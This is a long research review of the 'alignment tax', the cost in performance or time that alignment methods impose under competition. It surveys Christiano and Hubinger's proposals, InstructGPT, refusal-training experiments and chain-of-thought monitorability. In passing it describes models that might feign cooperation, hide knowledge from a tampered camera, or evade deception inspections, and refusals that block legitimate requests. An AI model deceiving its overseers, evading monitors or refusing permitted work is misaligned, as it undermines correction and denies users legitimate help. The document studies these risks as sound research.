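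Christiano first suggested that the conversion should take a fixed amount of work, however much had gone into the original AI. Dai thought there was obviously no such method. Christiano then asked only that the extra work be sublinear in the original work, as he also did in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He wanted a recipe for each research programme that might lead to powerful AI. The recipe would take the programme's hardware, types of model and training algorithms, and produce a safe AI as good as the one the programme would otherwise have built. He suspected that only some programmes had such a recipe.

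Dai made three objections:

- **Complexity.** An aligned AI has to contain a human controller or some elaborate way of working out what people value, whereas an AI that maximises paperclips does not. The added complexity makes the aligned AI more expensive to design, maintain, secure and improve.
- **Obstacles.** Efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist somewhere among all possible designs, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. They will find only that aligned systems take more time and money, for many untidy reasons.
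- **Combinations.** Two research programmes might each have a recipe, while a system that combined their products had none. Dai concluded that researchers would have to treat the whole world as one big research programme.

Christiano accepted that interactions between techniques would cause some new problems. He planned to align the first technique, then the second, then the two together, prioritising the combinations that developers seemed likely to deploy. He also thought it would be useful to show that a single programme had no safe and competitive version, because he expected this to persuade people to choose another programme or accept other safeguards.

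Christiano already had a possible negative result. Some algorithms build a model of human judgement and then search for the output that the model rates highest, as when a translation program looks for the translation that people would most admire. He thought these algorithms might be an insurmountable obstacle, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

Another participant in the discussion preferred to build the least powerful AI that could stabilise the world, then use the time gained to decide what to do next. A project with this plan has to build its AI before its rivals build theirs, but that AI doesn't have to match an unaligned system at every task. Christiano's recipe would let aligned systems keep up with their rivals indefinitely, so they have to be good at whatever the rivals are good at.

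Competition may therefore have helped select prosaic alignment itself. Kokotajlo suspected that Christiano's case for it was in effect a case for preparing in case only AI built with existing methods would be date-competitive. A developer without rivals could wait for a better theory of intelligence. But Christiano's other reason, that researchers could start immediately, would have appealed to that developer too.

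### The economical criterion in reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set a similar standard in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They wanted a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. By "economical" they meant that training an aligned agent should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents, "to defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents".

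In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a second system, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. If a task is too complicated for the user to judge alone, agents trained on simpler tasks can help. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI writing fantasy novels. The user would need a long time to read and assess each novel, so other agents would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

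Several features of reward modelling are meant to keep its alignment tax low. The user needs to give feedback on only some of the agent's behaviour, which matters because an agent might need the equivalent of weeks of play to learn one Atari game. The user needs only to recognise good results, and the agent works out which actions led to them. When researchers invent a better learning algorithm, developers can use it with the same reward model, so aligned agents benefit from general progress in AI.

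Leike and colleagues also say that an alignment method could fail because it takes too many resources. For example, developers could protect the reward model against manipulation by searching for inputs that fool it and asking the user to correct the errors. Even if this solved the problem, it might require more feedback than developers could practically obtain.

Competitiveness most clearly affected how they ranked methods. They judged training agents to imitate people "unlikely to be competitive" in the longer term. Imitation needs demonstrations from experts, who may be expensive, and a perfect imitator can do no better than the person it copies. They kept imitation as an intermediate step because agents trained this way might help with alignment research.

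Most of these choices would also make sense for a developer without rivals, since any developer would like cheap feedback and abilities beyond those of human experts. The influence of rivalry shows in the researchers' decision to compare aligned agents with agents trained in other ways, because they feared that someone would build unaligned agents if aligned ones were not competitive.

Hubinger was more optimistic about a different use of imitation. In amplification, *M* imitates a person who has help from *M*, so the performance it imitates can improve with each round. He thought this would probably be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine physical movements.

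In the reward-modelling paper, Leike and colleagues address single/single delegation, which means aligning one agent with one user. They set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should follow. They suggest that developers could give outsiders a "safety certificate", such as a score on a secret test, which might help to defuse competition, but their technical proposal leaves out the developers who would exchange these certificates.

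### Two tests out of four

Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, made competitiveness half of his standard for judging proposals. His four criteria are:

- **Outer alignment:** whether people would like a model that perfectly pursued the objective developers were training it for.
- **Inner alignment:** whether training produces a model that actually pursues that objective.
- **Training competitiveness:** whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could afford the training without throwing the whole lead away.
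- **Performance competitiveness:** whether the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

Training competitiveness only makes sense if there are rivals, because it measures the cost of training against a developer's lead over them. Christiano made the same comparison in his reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. Training competitiveness is a looser requirement than the one in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, because it lets the team give up part of its lead. Performance competitiveness is weaker evidence of concern about rivals, since a monopolist would also want its AI to be useful.

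STEM AI is one of the narrower proposals on Hubinger's list. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that its reasoning was confined to those subjects. A model with little information about people would be worse at deceiving them. The table compares Hubinger's judgements of two proposals, STEM AI and amplification with regular inspections.

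| Criterion | Amplification with inspections | STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether a huge hierarchy of people consulting one another would give aligned answers | Unlikely in the limit, where the best problem-solvers would probably have aims that conflict with people's |
| Inner alignment | Depends on whether inspectors catch deception early enough | Unclear; the model might create other models that think about people |
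| Training competitiveness | Likely for intellectual tasks, unless models rarely pass inspection | Depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language or robotics |
| Performance competitiveness | Good if people can break every hard task into easier ones | A major concern, though scientific discoveries alone could be extremely valuable |

Hubinger does not rank the proposals or give them numerical scores, so his comparison does not show that competitiveness eliminated any of them. He thought the main weakness of narrow systems was the jobs they could not do. STEM AI could cure diseases but could not negotiate a contract or run a company, and someone else might build a more general AI to do those jobs.

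Hubinger also worried that STEM AI would not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not modeling people. It might produce technology that made other advanced AI easier to build without making that AI any safer. Both drawbacks would matter much less to a developer with no competitors, which could benefit from the medical discoveries and take its time developing general AI. The comparison between the two proposals therefore depends partly on how many other developers there are, even though each proposal describes only one.

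Microscope AI, another proposal on the list, is similar in this respect. Developers would train a model to predict data and then study what it had learned, leaving all decisions to people. Hubinger thought this might be competitive for a small number of important decisions, where a human decision-maker adds little to the cost. It would not be competitive for the many decisions too minor to be worth a person's time. Christiano argued on Arbital that efficient systems must eventually need almost no human labour, which would rule out microscope AI for most purposes.

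Other proposals add a component to stay competitive. Hubinger describes a form of amplification that also rewards *M* for helping a person succeed at some task. This reward provides more information for training and can teach long-term planning, which imitation alone might not. But it also partly trains *M* to choose its answers for their consequences. Hubinger had hoped that inspectors could rule out deception by checking that a model did not do this, and the reward makes that check harder.

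Debate involves a similar trade-off. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, so training can go only as fast as people can judge debates. Developers could speed this up by training another model to predict the judge's decisions, but Hubinger warned that this could create new safety problems. A developer with plenty of time could keep the human judge instead.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same two tests to a later proposal, in which people would get useful work from a model that only makes predictions. It requires that the approach not impose too large an alignment tax. Training competitiveness becomes "implementation competitiveness", which is how hard it is to obtain the intended model. Performance competitiveness keeps its name but now means whether that model could compete with other AI systems that might exist. The first definition no longer includes the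 developer's lead, and the second now includes rival systems.

Carlsmith lists competitiveness as one of six components of an AI safety goal, along with verification and scaling. He defines scaling as how confident one wants to be that a technique would also work on more capable models. Because the components are separate, researchers can be strict about one and lenient about another, whereas Christiano asked for methods that met all of his standards at once.

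### A dilemma that competition creates

A few months before he distinguished three kinds of competitiveness, Kokotajlo argued in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* that competition might force researchers to use more dangerous training methods. He conjectured that the best AI would come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system lacking any one of these would be much less competitive.

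He imagined that the most effective route to general intelligence was to evolve huge neural networks in a varied collection of video games. Suppose a safety team wants to use debate. It has two options:

1. It can train a model from scratch to win debates. The model may be safe, but it will be less capable than one that learned from the games.
2. It can train a model on the games and then retrain it to debate. The model may be highly capable, but it could have acquired dangerous goals before the retraining began, and might pretend to cooperate.

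Kokotajlo concluded that competitive methods of prosaic alignment would have to deliberately create misaligned systems and then try to align them. He recognised that a less competitive method could still be useful if campaigners persuaded the world not to build the more dangerous kind of AI, but he thought this would also be hard.

The dilemma is unusually clear evidence that competitiveness limits which methods developers can choose. A developer without rivals could choose the first option and accept a weaker system. Competition makes that option unattractive, which leaves a method that Kokotajlo considered much riskier.

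Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He thought amplification and debate relied on the assumption, which their supporters seldom stated, that learning from language would be enough to produce a competitive system. He thought it probably was enough, particularly if the first highly advanced AI was mainly meant to help build the next one. In that case, a model trained from scratch on language would lose little competitiveness, and the first option would be viable after all.

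Christiano doubted that predicting text or imitating people would be competitive by itself, but he also rejected the choice between the two options. He imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, so that the question-answerer always had all of the agent's knowledge. Its answers could help people supervise the agent throughout training. He thought adding the question-answerer after training would work less well, because it would have less knowledge than the agent it was supposed to explain.

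Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also had to answer questions. Christiano thought it probably would, but called this an empirical matter with two parts. The first is whether a network that plays and answers questions has to be much larger than one that only plays. He expected answering questions to add only a constant amount of work, since the answers would draw only on information already in the model. The second is whether training can find such a network in only slightly more time.

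Rohin Shah thought that joint training made the dilemma much less serious, though he said it was hard to predict whether the question-answerer would need a lot of resources. Another reader replied that finding a method that worked and stayed competitive might be as hard as the alignment problem itself. Christiano had described how many resources the question-answerer should use, but not how to make it answer honestly.

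Kokotajlo later wrote that he should have been less worried about models trained to predict text. They did not seem to have become agents with goals of their own, so retraining them was less dangerous than he had feared. This supports Hubinger's answer for that kind of model, but it is less reassuring about systems that developers later train as agents by trial and error, which are closer to the ones in Kokotajlo's example.

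In 2021, Christiano and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center wrote a report on how to make a question-answerer honest, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that people still see it there. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but its question-answerer might learn to tell people whatever they would conclude from the camera footage.

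The report tests each proposal by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail, either by giving false answers or by being uncompetitive. One proposal is to use AI to speed up scientific research until people understand everything the guarding system knows. But the system might learn useful ideas in training much faster than scientists could explain them, and developers would then have to hold it back while the scientists caught up. A developer with no competitors might accept the delay, so this objection depends largely on rivalry, unlike the objection about false answers.

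### Rivals as a standard to match

In all of these proposals, researchers treat competitors as a level of cost and performance that an aligned system has to match. They estimate what an unaligned system could do and compare their own method with it. In the models of AI races described earlier, competitors make choices and may respond to cheaper safety by building something more powerful. None of the proposals covers what a competitor would do after learning of the new method.

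The unaligned benchmark therefore makes rivalry between developers a design constraint in alignment research, but the research does not study rivalry itself, and the technical problem is still how one developer can align one system. Christiano would have had less reason to start from such a dangerous design if nobody else might build it, and Kokotajlo's dilemma would largely disappear if developers could settle for a weaker system.

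The benchmark can change, because Christiano's recipe is supposed to work on new technology as it appears. If a rival found a better training algorithm, an aligned system could use it too. This accounts for competitors who become more capable, but not for those who take greater risks in response to a lower alignment tax, or whose AI systems interfere with the aligned one.

Christiano deliberately left some of these problems out. Dai asked whether an AI was safe if it let messages from other AIs lead its user to false conclusions. Christiano replied that it could still be "benign", his word at the time for an AI that was not actively pursuing anything bad. He compared it to a window, which is harmless but doesn't protect people from everything they might see through it. He treated how well the user would fare in a conflict as a separate question.

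Dai also expected AI systems to form coalitions that could defeat any system unable to join them. Christiano thought that bargaining among AIs didn't look like a big problem, and that people could treat it mostly separately from controlling AIs. Dai doubted that researchers could foresee all such problems in time. He asked what an aligned AI would do if its rivals improved themselves with new components that were incompatible with the aligned AI's method of control.

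Christiano's replies can be read as a sensible division of labour, though critics could take them as an admission of neglect. A team developing a cheaper vaccine needs a target price, but it doesn't have to study how governments negotiate with drug companies. Similarly, alignment researchers can try to reduce the cost of a safe system while economists study how companies would respond to the lower cost. The researchers can then work on a method without first predicting the number or behaviour of competitors.

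The division works fairly well for competition among developers. Christiano demands systems almost as good as the benchmark. Models of risk compensation also support preferring a very low alignment tax, although he did not derive his demand from such a model.

It works less well for interactions among AI systems, such as the imagined war between two governments whose systems were bad at bargaining. Researchers can find such weaknesses only by studying several systems together, and the results may change which abilities each system needs.

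## What experiments on the alignment tax measure

Christiano regarded the cost of adding a question-answerer to an AI as an empirical question. Since 2021, researchers have measured the alignment tax of several simpler methods. Most studies compare a language model's test scores before and after changing it to make it safer or more helpful.

Jan Leike, who led the 2018 work on reward modelling and later jointly led OpenAI's alignment team, separates three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

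- **Performance tax:** the ability that a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- **Development tax:** the researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback that alignment requires.
- **Time-to-deployment tax:** the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike's three kinds of alignment tax resemble the three kinds of competitiveness that Kokotajlo distinguished, but Kokotajlo compared a system with its competitors, while Leike's baseline can be an earlier version of the same model. A model might lose a tenth of its ability through alignment and still outperform every competing system. It might also lose none of its ability and perform worse than all of them.

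Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra compute a developer needs to make up the loss. A model can often do better by writing several answers and submitting the best. If an aligned model always needs two answers to match an unaligned model's one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, its average compute use rises by 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent, which counts all four answers as extra.) A company can compare a figure like this, but not a lower test score, with a competitor's price.

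### A prompt that confused small models

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of whether the alignment tax grows with model size. The researchers used language models they had trained at Anthropic, with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Their simplest alignment method was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They gave the models the same tasks with and without this prompt.

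On two tests of writing Python programs, the prompt significantly lowered the scores of the smaller models, apparently by confusing them, but noticeably raised the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount across model sizes. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did, so the coding results are more informative.

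Those results fit Christiano's hope that alignment would take a shrinking share of resources as systems became more powerful. But prompting is a very mild form of alignment, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive methods might still impose an alignment tax.

The prompt also took up more than half of what a model could read at once, and the model had to process it again for every request. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a model to make the same predictions without the prompt that it had previously made with it. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the one with the prompt about 53 per cent of the time, so removing the prompt slightly reduced quality.

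### How InstructGPT recovered its losses

Training that changes a model more deeply can damage abilities it already has. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, encountered this problem when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike were among their co-authors. The training had three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
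2. People ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The model practised answering requests, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

After the third step, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests. The most notable losses were in answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP tests), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They wanted to avoid it because it "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable" on those tasks.

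A plausible explanation is that the third step rewarded the model only for good answers to customers' requests, so it could lose abilities that those requests seldom used. Ouyang and colleagues therefore mixed GPT-3's original training into the third step. At each update, the procedure was as follows:

1. Score the model's answers to a batch of requests, and calculate which adjustment to the network would raise the scores.
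2. Take random passages from the data used to train GPT-3, and calculate which adjustment would make the network better at predicting them.
3. Multiply the second adjustment by a coefficient, γ, add it to the first, and apply the total to the network.

The training thus maximised:

reward − β × drift + γ × log-probability of the original text

Here "drift" measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model that imitated people. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Training used 256,000 answers and roughly two million passages of original text.

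The mixture reduced the performance losses on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. People liked its answers about as much as they had without the mixture.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Even with a penalty 100 times the usual size, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did not fully recover its performance on DROP and SQuAD. Its scores from the reward model were also much lower, so it lost much of the benefit of alignment.

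The successful remedy also lowered some scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. In the basic question-and-answer format, the largest model gave true and informative answers 75 per cent of the time without the mixture and 69 per cent with it, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-3. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 52 to 29 per cent. The results were more mixed when the researchers added an instruction to be careful, but the experiment shows that a method can recover lost capability by giving up some of the improvement in alignment.

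The development tax was modest. The final stage for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses that the whole project, including researchers' and contractors' work, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. He thinks most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of a larger project. The work took about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three for later models, because OpenAI could reuse code and data. Leike expects this saving to end when models do work that people can't easily judge, because developers will then need new methods.

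InstructGPT is unusually good evidence that the demand for a low alignment tax changed an alignment method. The researchers found a loss of performance, changed the training to reduce it, and rejected an alternative that reduced it less effectively. They explained that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax. However, they tried to match GPT-3, OpenAI's own model, and did not test InstructGPT against another company's product.

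### What refusals cost a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training such a model to refuse harmful requests. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by giving Qwen-32B-instruct extra training in reasoning. They then trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, or SafeChain, which includes long reasoning about each request.

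The table gives their results. The reasoning score is an average over three tests of mathematics and science. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful score | Change from the reasoning model | Change from the original |
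|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Qwen-32B-instruct) | 40.8 | 16.7 | | |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 | | +22.6 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 | −30.9 | −8.3 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 | −7.1 | +15.6 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but lowered its average score on three tests by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain erased about a third of that gain, but left the model nearly twice as likely as the original model to answer harmfully. Nearly half of SafeChain's effect on the average comes from a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, of which the model solved 12 before safety training and 9 after. The DirectRefusal result is more reliable because scores fell sharply on all three tests.

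The tax also varied between models. SafeChain lowered the score of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only 1 point on GPQA, a test of advanced science. Huang and colleagues suggest the drop was small because SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, so their style was familiar. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA with no measurable gain in safety, as its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5.

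Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment is too narrow to settle this, because they used few safety examples and did not mix in reasoning problems the way Ouyang and colleagues mixed in text from GPT-3's original training. The SafeChain paper had already reported that its safety training could improve a model's reasoning on some tests.

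The size of the tax in this experiment also depends on whether researchers measure computing time and delay or lost performance. Safety training on eight powerful processors took only 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, but it sometimes caused a very large loss of performance.

### Readable reasoning at the price of more compute

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) estimates the alignment tax of deploying models whose reasoning is easier to monitor. The researchers trained a series of models that differed up to a hundredfold in pretraining compute, ran each one with different amounts of reasoning, and compared models that did equally well on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

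They found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more compute to produce its answer. As an invented example, suppose the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per word and writes 1,000 words, while the smaller one uses 0.2 units per word but needs 8,000. The smaller model then uses 1,600 units instead of 1,000, a tax of 60 per cent. Leike proposed this method for measuring a performance tax.

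OpenAI calls the extra compute a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the small loss of capability when a developer uses a fixed amount of compute on the smaller model, though the larger one would have given better results. OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would have to wait.

The comparison is closer to Christiano's unaligned benchmark than a test of one model before and after training would be, because its standard is the most capable option the developer had with the same resources. But all the models in the series were OpenAI's, so the result does not show how a monitorable model would compare with a competitor's.

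### Choosing a baseline

Several works from 2026 define the tax by a formula, and their definitions differ in ways that can change the answer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's general test score after safety training from the score of the pretrained model:

tax = score before − score after

If safety training raises the score, the tax is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead starts from a reasoning model that has not yet had safety training and counts only losses, so the tax is zero if reasoning improves.

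The results of Huang and colleagues show how much the measured tax depends on the starting point. The version trained on SafeChain had a tax of 7.1 points relative to the reasoning model, but minus 15.6 points relative to the original model, because it kept most of what it had gained from reasoning training. The first figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to add safety training, but a customer would care only about how the finished model compared with others on sale.

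*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses another baseline to study whether the alignment tax is higher in some languages than in others. It takes four large, safety-trained open models and removes the pattern of internal activity that makes them refuse requests. This isolates the part of the tax that comes from refusals but leaves the effects of other alignment training in place. The baseline is fairly realistic, because anyone with enough computing power can modify an open model this way and offer the result as an alternative to the original.

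Researchers disagree on whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, warns against assuming that alignment must reduce usefulness, because different studies have measured different trade-offs. It recommends testing safety, usefulness and people's preferences together.

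Researchers can also reduce the loss in several ways. One is to merge the versions of a model from before and after alignment, which the 2025 survey describes as the most successful remedy in an early comparison, though not a complete one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two others. One uses shorter reasoning in the safety examples, which achieved a better trade-off, and the other leaves the parts of the network most important for reasoning unchanged. These methods suggest that the tax is not an unavoidable, fixed amount.

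*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of adding a method to a developer's existing training process as part of the alignment tax, along with the loss of capability, because developers are more likely to adopt a method when both are low. Its method only adds synthetic text to the training data and requires no new algorithm. The paper reports that the method has a marginal effect on general capability, and that minor changes should deal with it.

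### A limit on lost capability

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, of Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, used the alignment tax to decide which alignment methods to accept. They had teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each team spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on small open models.

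The agents had to roughly preserve the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues tested each model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions. They disqualified a method if the model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This rule can miss a substantial loss. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model answers 60 per cent of them correctly before alignment training. The confidence interval for that score runs from about 56 to 64 per cent. If alignment training lowers the score to 52 per cent, the new interval runs from about 48 to 56 per cent. The two intervals just overlap, so the method would pass despite a fall of 8 points. The number of questions is invented, and a longer test would detect smaller losses.

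Chen and colleagues claim to have "largely" preserved general capability, and they point out that the methods might harm abilities they did not test. A version of their paper on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the word "largely" from its abstract.

The best methods improved the models' behaviour on all ten problems, including on safety tests that the agents had not seen. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, though the people had only one attempt and the agents could learn from their own failures. Some of the human ideas made models safer but failed the capability check, so the researchers scored them zero.

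The limit on lost capability therefore determined which methods counted as successful. It did not reward the agents for making the tax as small as possible, because a method that slightly reduced capability could score as well as one that preserved it fully. The limit also did not depend on competitors, since Chen and colleagues compared each model only with its own untrained version.

The experiment also suggests that AI could reduce the other two taxes. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the processors that trained the models. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

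In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65 per cent on simulated conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The two scores cover only the ten problems in the study, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

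### When alignment makes a product better

Some alignment training makes a model more valuable. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By this measure the performance tax was strongly negative, although the same training lowered some benchmark scores.

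Leike explains that pretrained models are hard to use because they aren't trying to help. He thinks most OpenAI customers would prefer InstructGPT to a pretrained model of similar size, even if the pretrained model used much more compute to answer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should take the possibility of a negative tax seriously. The scale that markovial and Dakara describe starts at no tax, so it leaves out negative ones.

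However, InstructGPT's popularity is mainly evidence about training a model to be helpful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, and the resulting models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Leike notes that people's preference for InstructGPT does not reflect the effect of content restrictions, which could impose their own tax if they led a model to refuse legitimate requests. A product can therefore gain value from one part of its alignment training and lose it from another.

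A company facing competition has a strong reason to adopt the profitable part of alignment training, whether or not it cares about safety. The widespread use of such training is therefore poor evidence that companies would accept a positive tax. A total that combines the profitable and unprofitable parts may also hide the tax imposed by the precautions that competition discourages.

### Converting lost performance into lost time

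Christiano wrote that a developer might be able to accept a loss of competitiveness in line with the size of its lead. Applying this test requires measuring the loss and the lead in the same units. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reports that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 25 days of progress.

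Between February 2024 and June 2026, models that reached the top of the index stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. At 25 days a point, that equals about two points, which was also the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 helped to align. The table converts some other alignment taxes at the same rate.

| Cost of alignment | Equivalent |
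|---|---|
| A loss of 1 index point | About 25 days' delay |
| A loss of 2 index points | About seven weeks' delay |
| A loss of 5 index points | About four months' delay |
| Three months of alignment training | A loss of about 3.6 index points |
| 60 hours of alignment training | A loss of about 0.1 index points |

If a new leader had lost more than two points through alignment, another model would typically have overtaken it within the equivalent delay. But some new leaders replaced a model from the same company, so seven weeks understates companies' leads over one another. Companies can also do some alignment work while still developing a model, and three months of work would then delay its release by less than three months.

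The calculation requires a loss in index points, but the experiments mostly measure losses on particular tests. A 7-point fall in the average used by Huang and colleagues is not the same as a 7-point fall on Epoch's index. To find the equivalent delay, researchers would have to run enough benchmarks on a model before and after alignment training to calculate its index score each time.

### How much tax a market would allow

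Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. Christiano thought society had a good chance of coping with a 10 per cent gap. Both could be right, since a company might lose most of its customers over a difference that had little effect on humanity's share of resources.

Leike is much more tolerant of an alignment tax when an AI is doing alignment research, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment were. He believes companies should share the results freely, so the AI doesn't have to outperform a rival's. Suppose that aligning each new model would take 1 per cent of its development cost if the research AI had no tax. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that share to only 11 per cent. Leike thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for this purpose.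 He would still want to avoid delay, because alignment has to keep up with progress in capability.

Like Christiano, Leike sets a stricter limit when competitors are close. He also gives reasons to prefer a low tax even without competitors, because customers pay less for a weaker model and every day of delay loses sales. The experiments do not test these judgements about how large a tax developers can accept.

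The GPQA scores that Huang and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison between developers, because different teams made the three reasoning models from the same original model. The columns below show what would happen if only the maker of s1.1-32B used SafeChain, and if all three teams did.

| Model | Nobody uses SafeChain | Only s1.1-32B uses it | All three use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
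| DeepSeek's model | 55.6 | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 | 49.5 | 41.4 |

If only s1.1-32B has the safety training, it falls from first place to second. Requiring every developer to use SafeChain would not restore its lead, because DeepSeek's model loses much less from the same training. An agreement to share the burden of alignment could therefore still favour some developers over others. The differences are small enough that another test might rank the models differently, and these were research models, not products competing for customers.

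Researchers can thus measure the alignment tax, but they have rarely done so under competition. Leike's closest example from a real market is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with precautions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer precautions, and more people adopted them. Leike points out that the products also differed in several other ways, so one cannot tell from their popularity how many customers OpenAI lost because of the precautions.

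## What counts of published research show

Alignment researchers treat competitors as a standard to match, and counts of published papers can help show whether they also study competition itself. A count by topic can test only the narrower complaint that few researchers study competition among developers or interaction among AI systems. It can't show whether competition motivated a paper or constrained the method's design, because a paper on iterated amplification goes under the same heading whether or not its author was thinking about competitors.

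### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined this as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They searched the websites by hand and searched a preprint archive for titles containing certain words.

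They found 80 papers and gave each one a single category, even when several fitted.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
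| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% |

Multi-agent safety covers risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues give the examples of self-driving cars that collide because they fail to cooperate, and fairly simple pricing algorithms that appear to have colluded on fuel prices.

The largest category includes amplification and debate, two methods shaped by the demand for competitiveness. The companies therefore published most in the area where rivalry had constrained how methods were designed, and they published nothing that fitted best in the interaction category. Both sides of the argument over neglect could cite this result.

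### Research that the count leaves out

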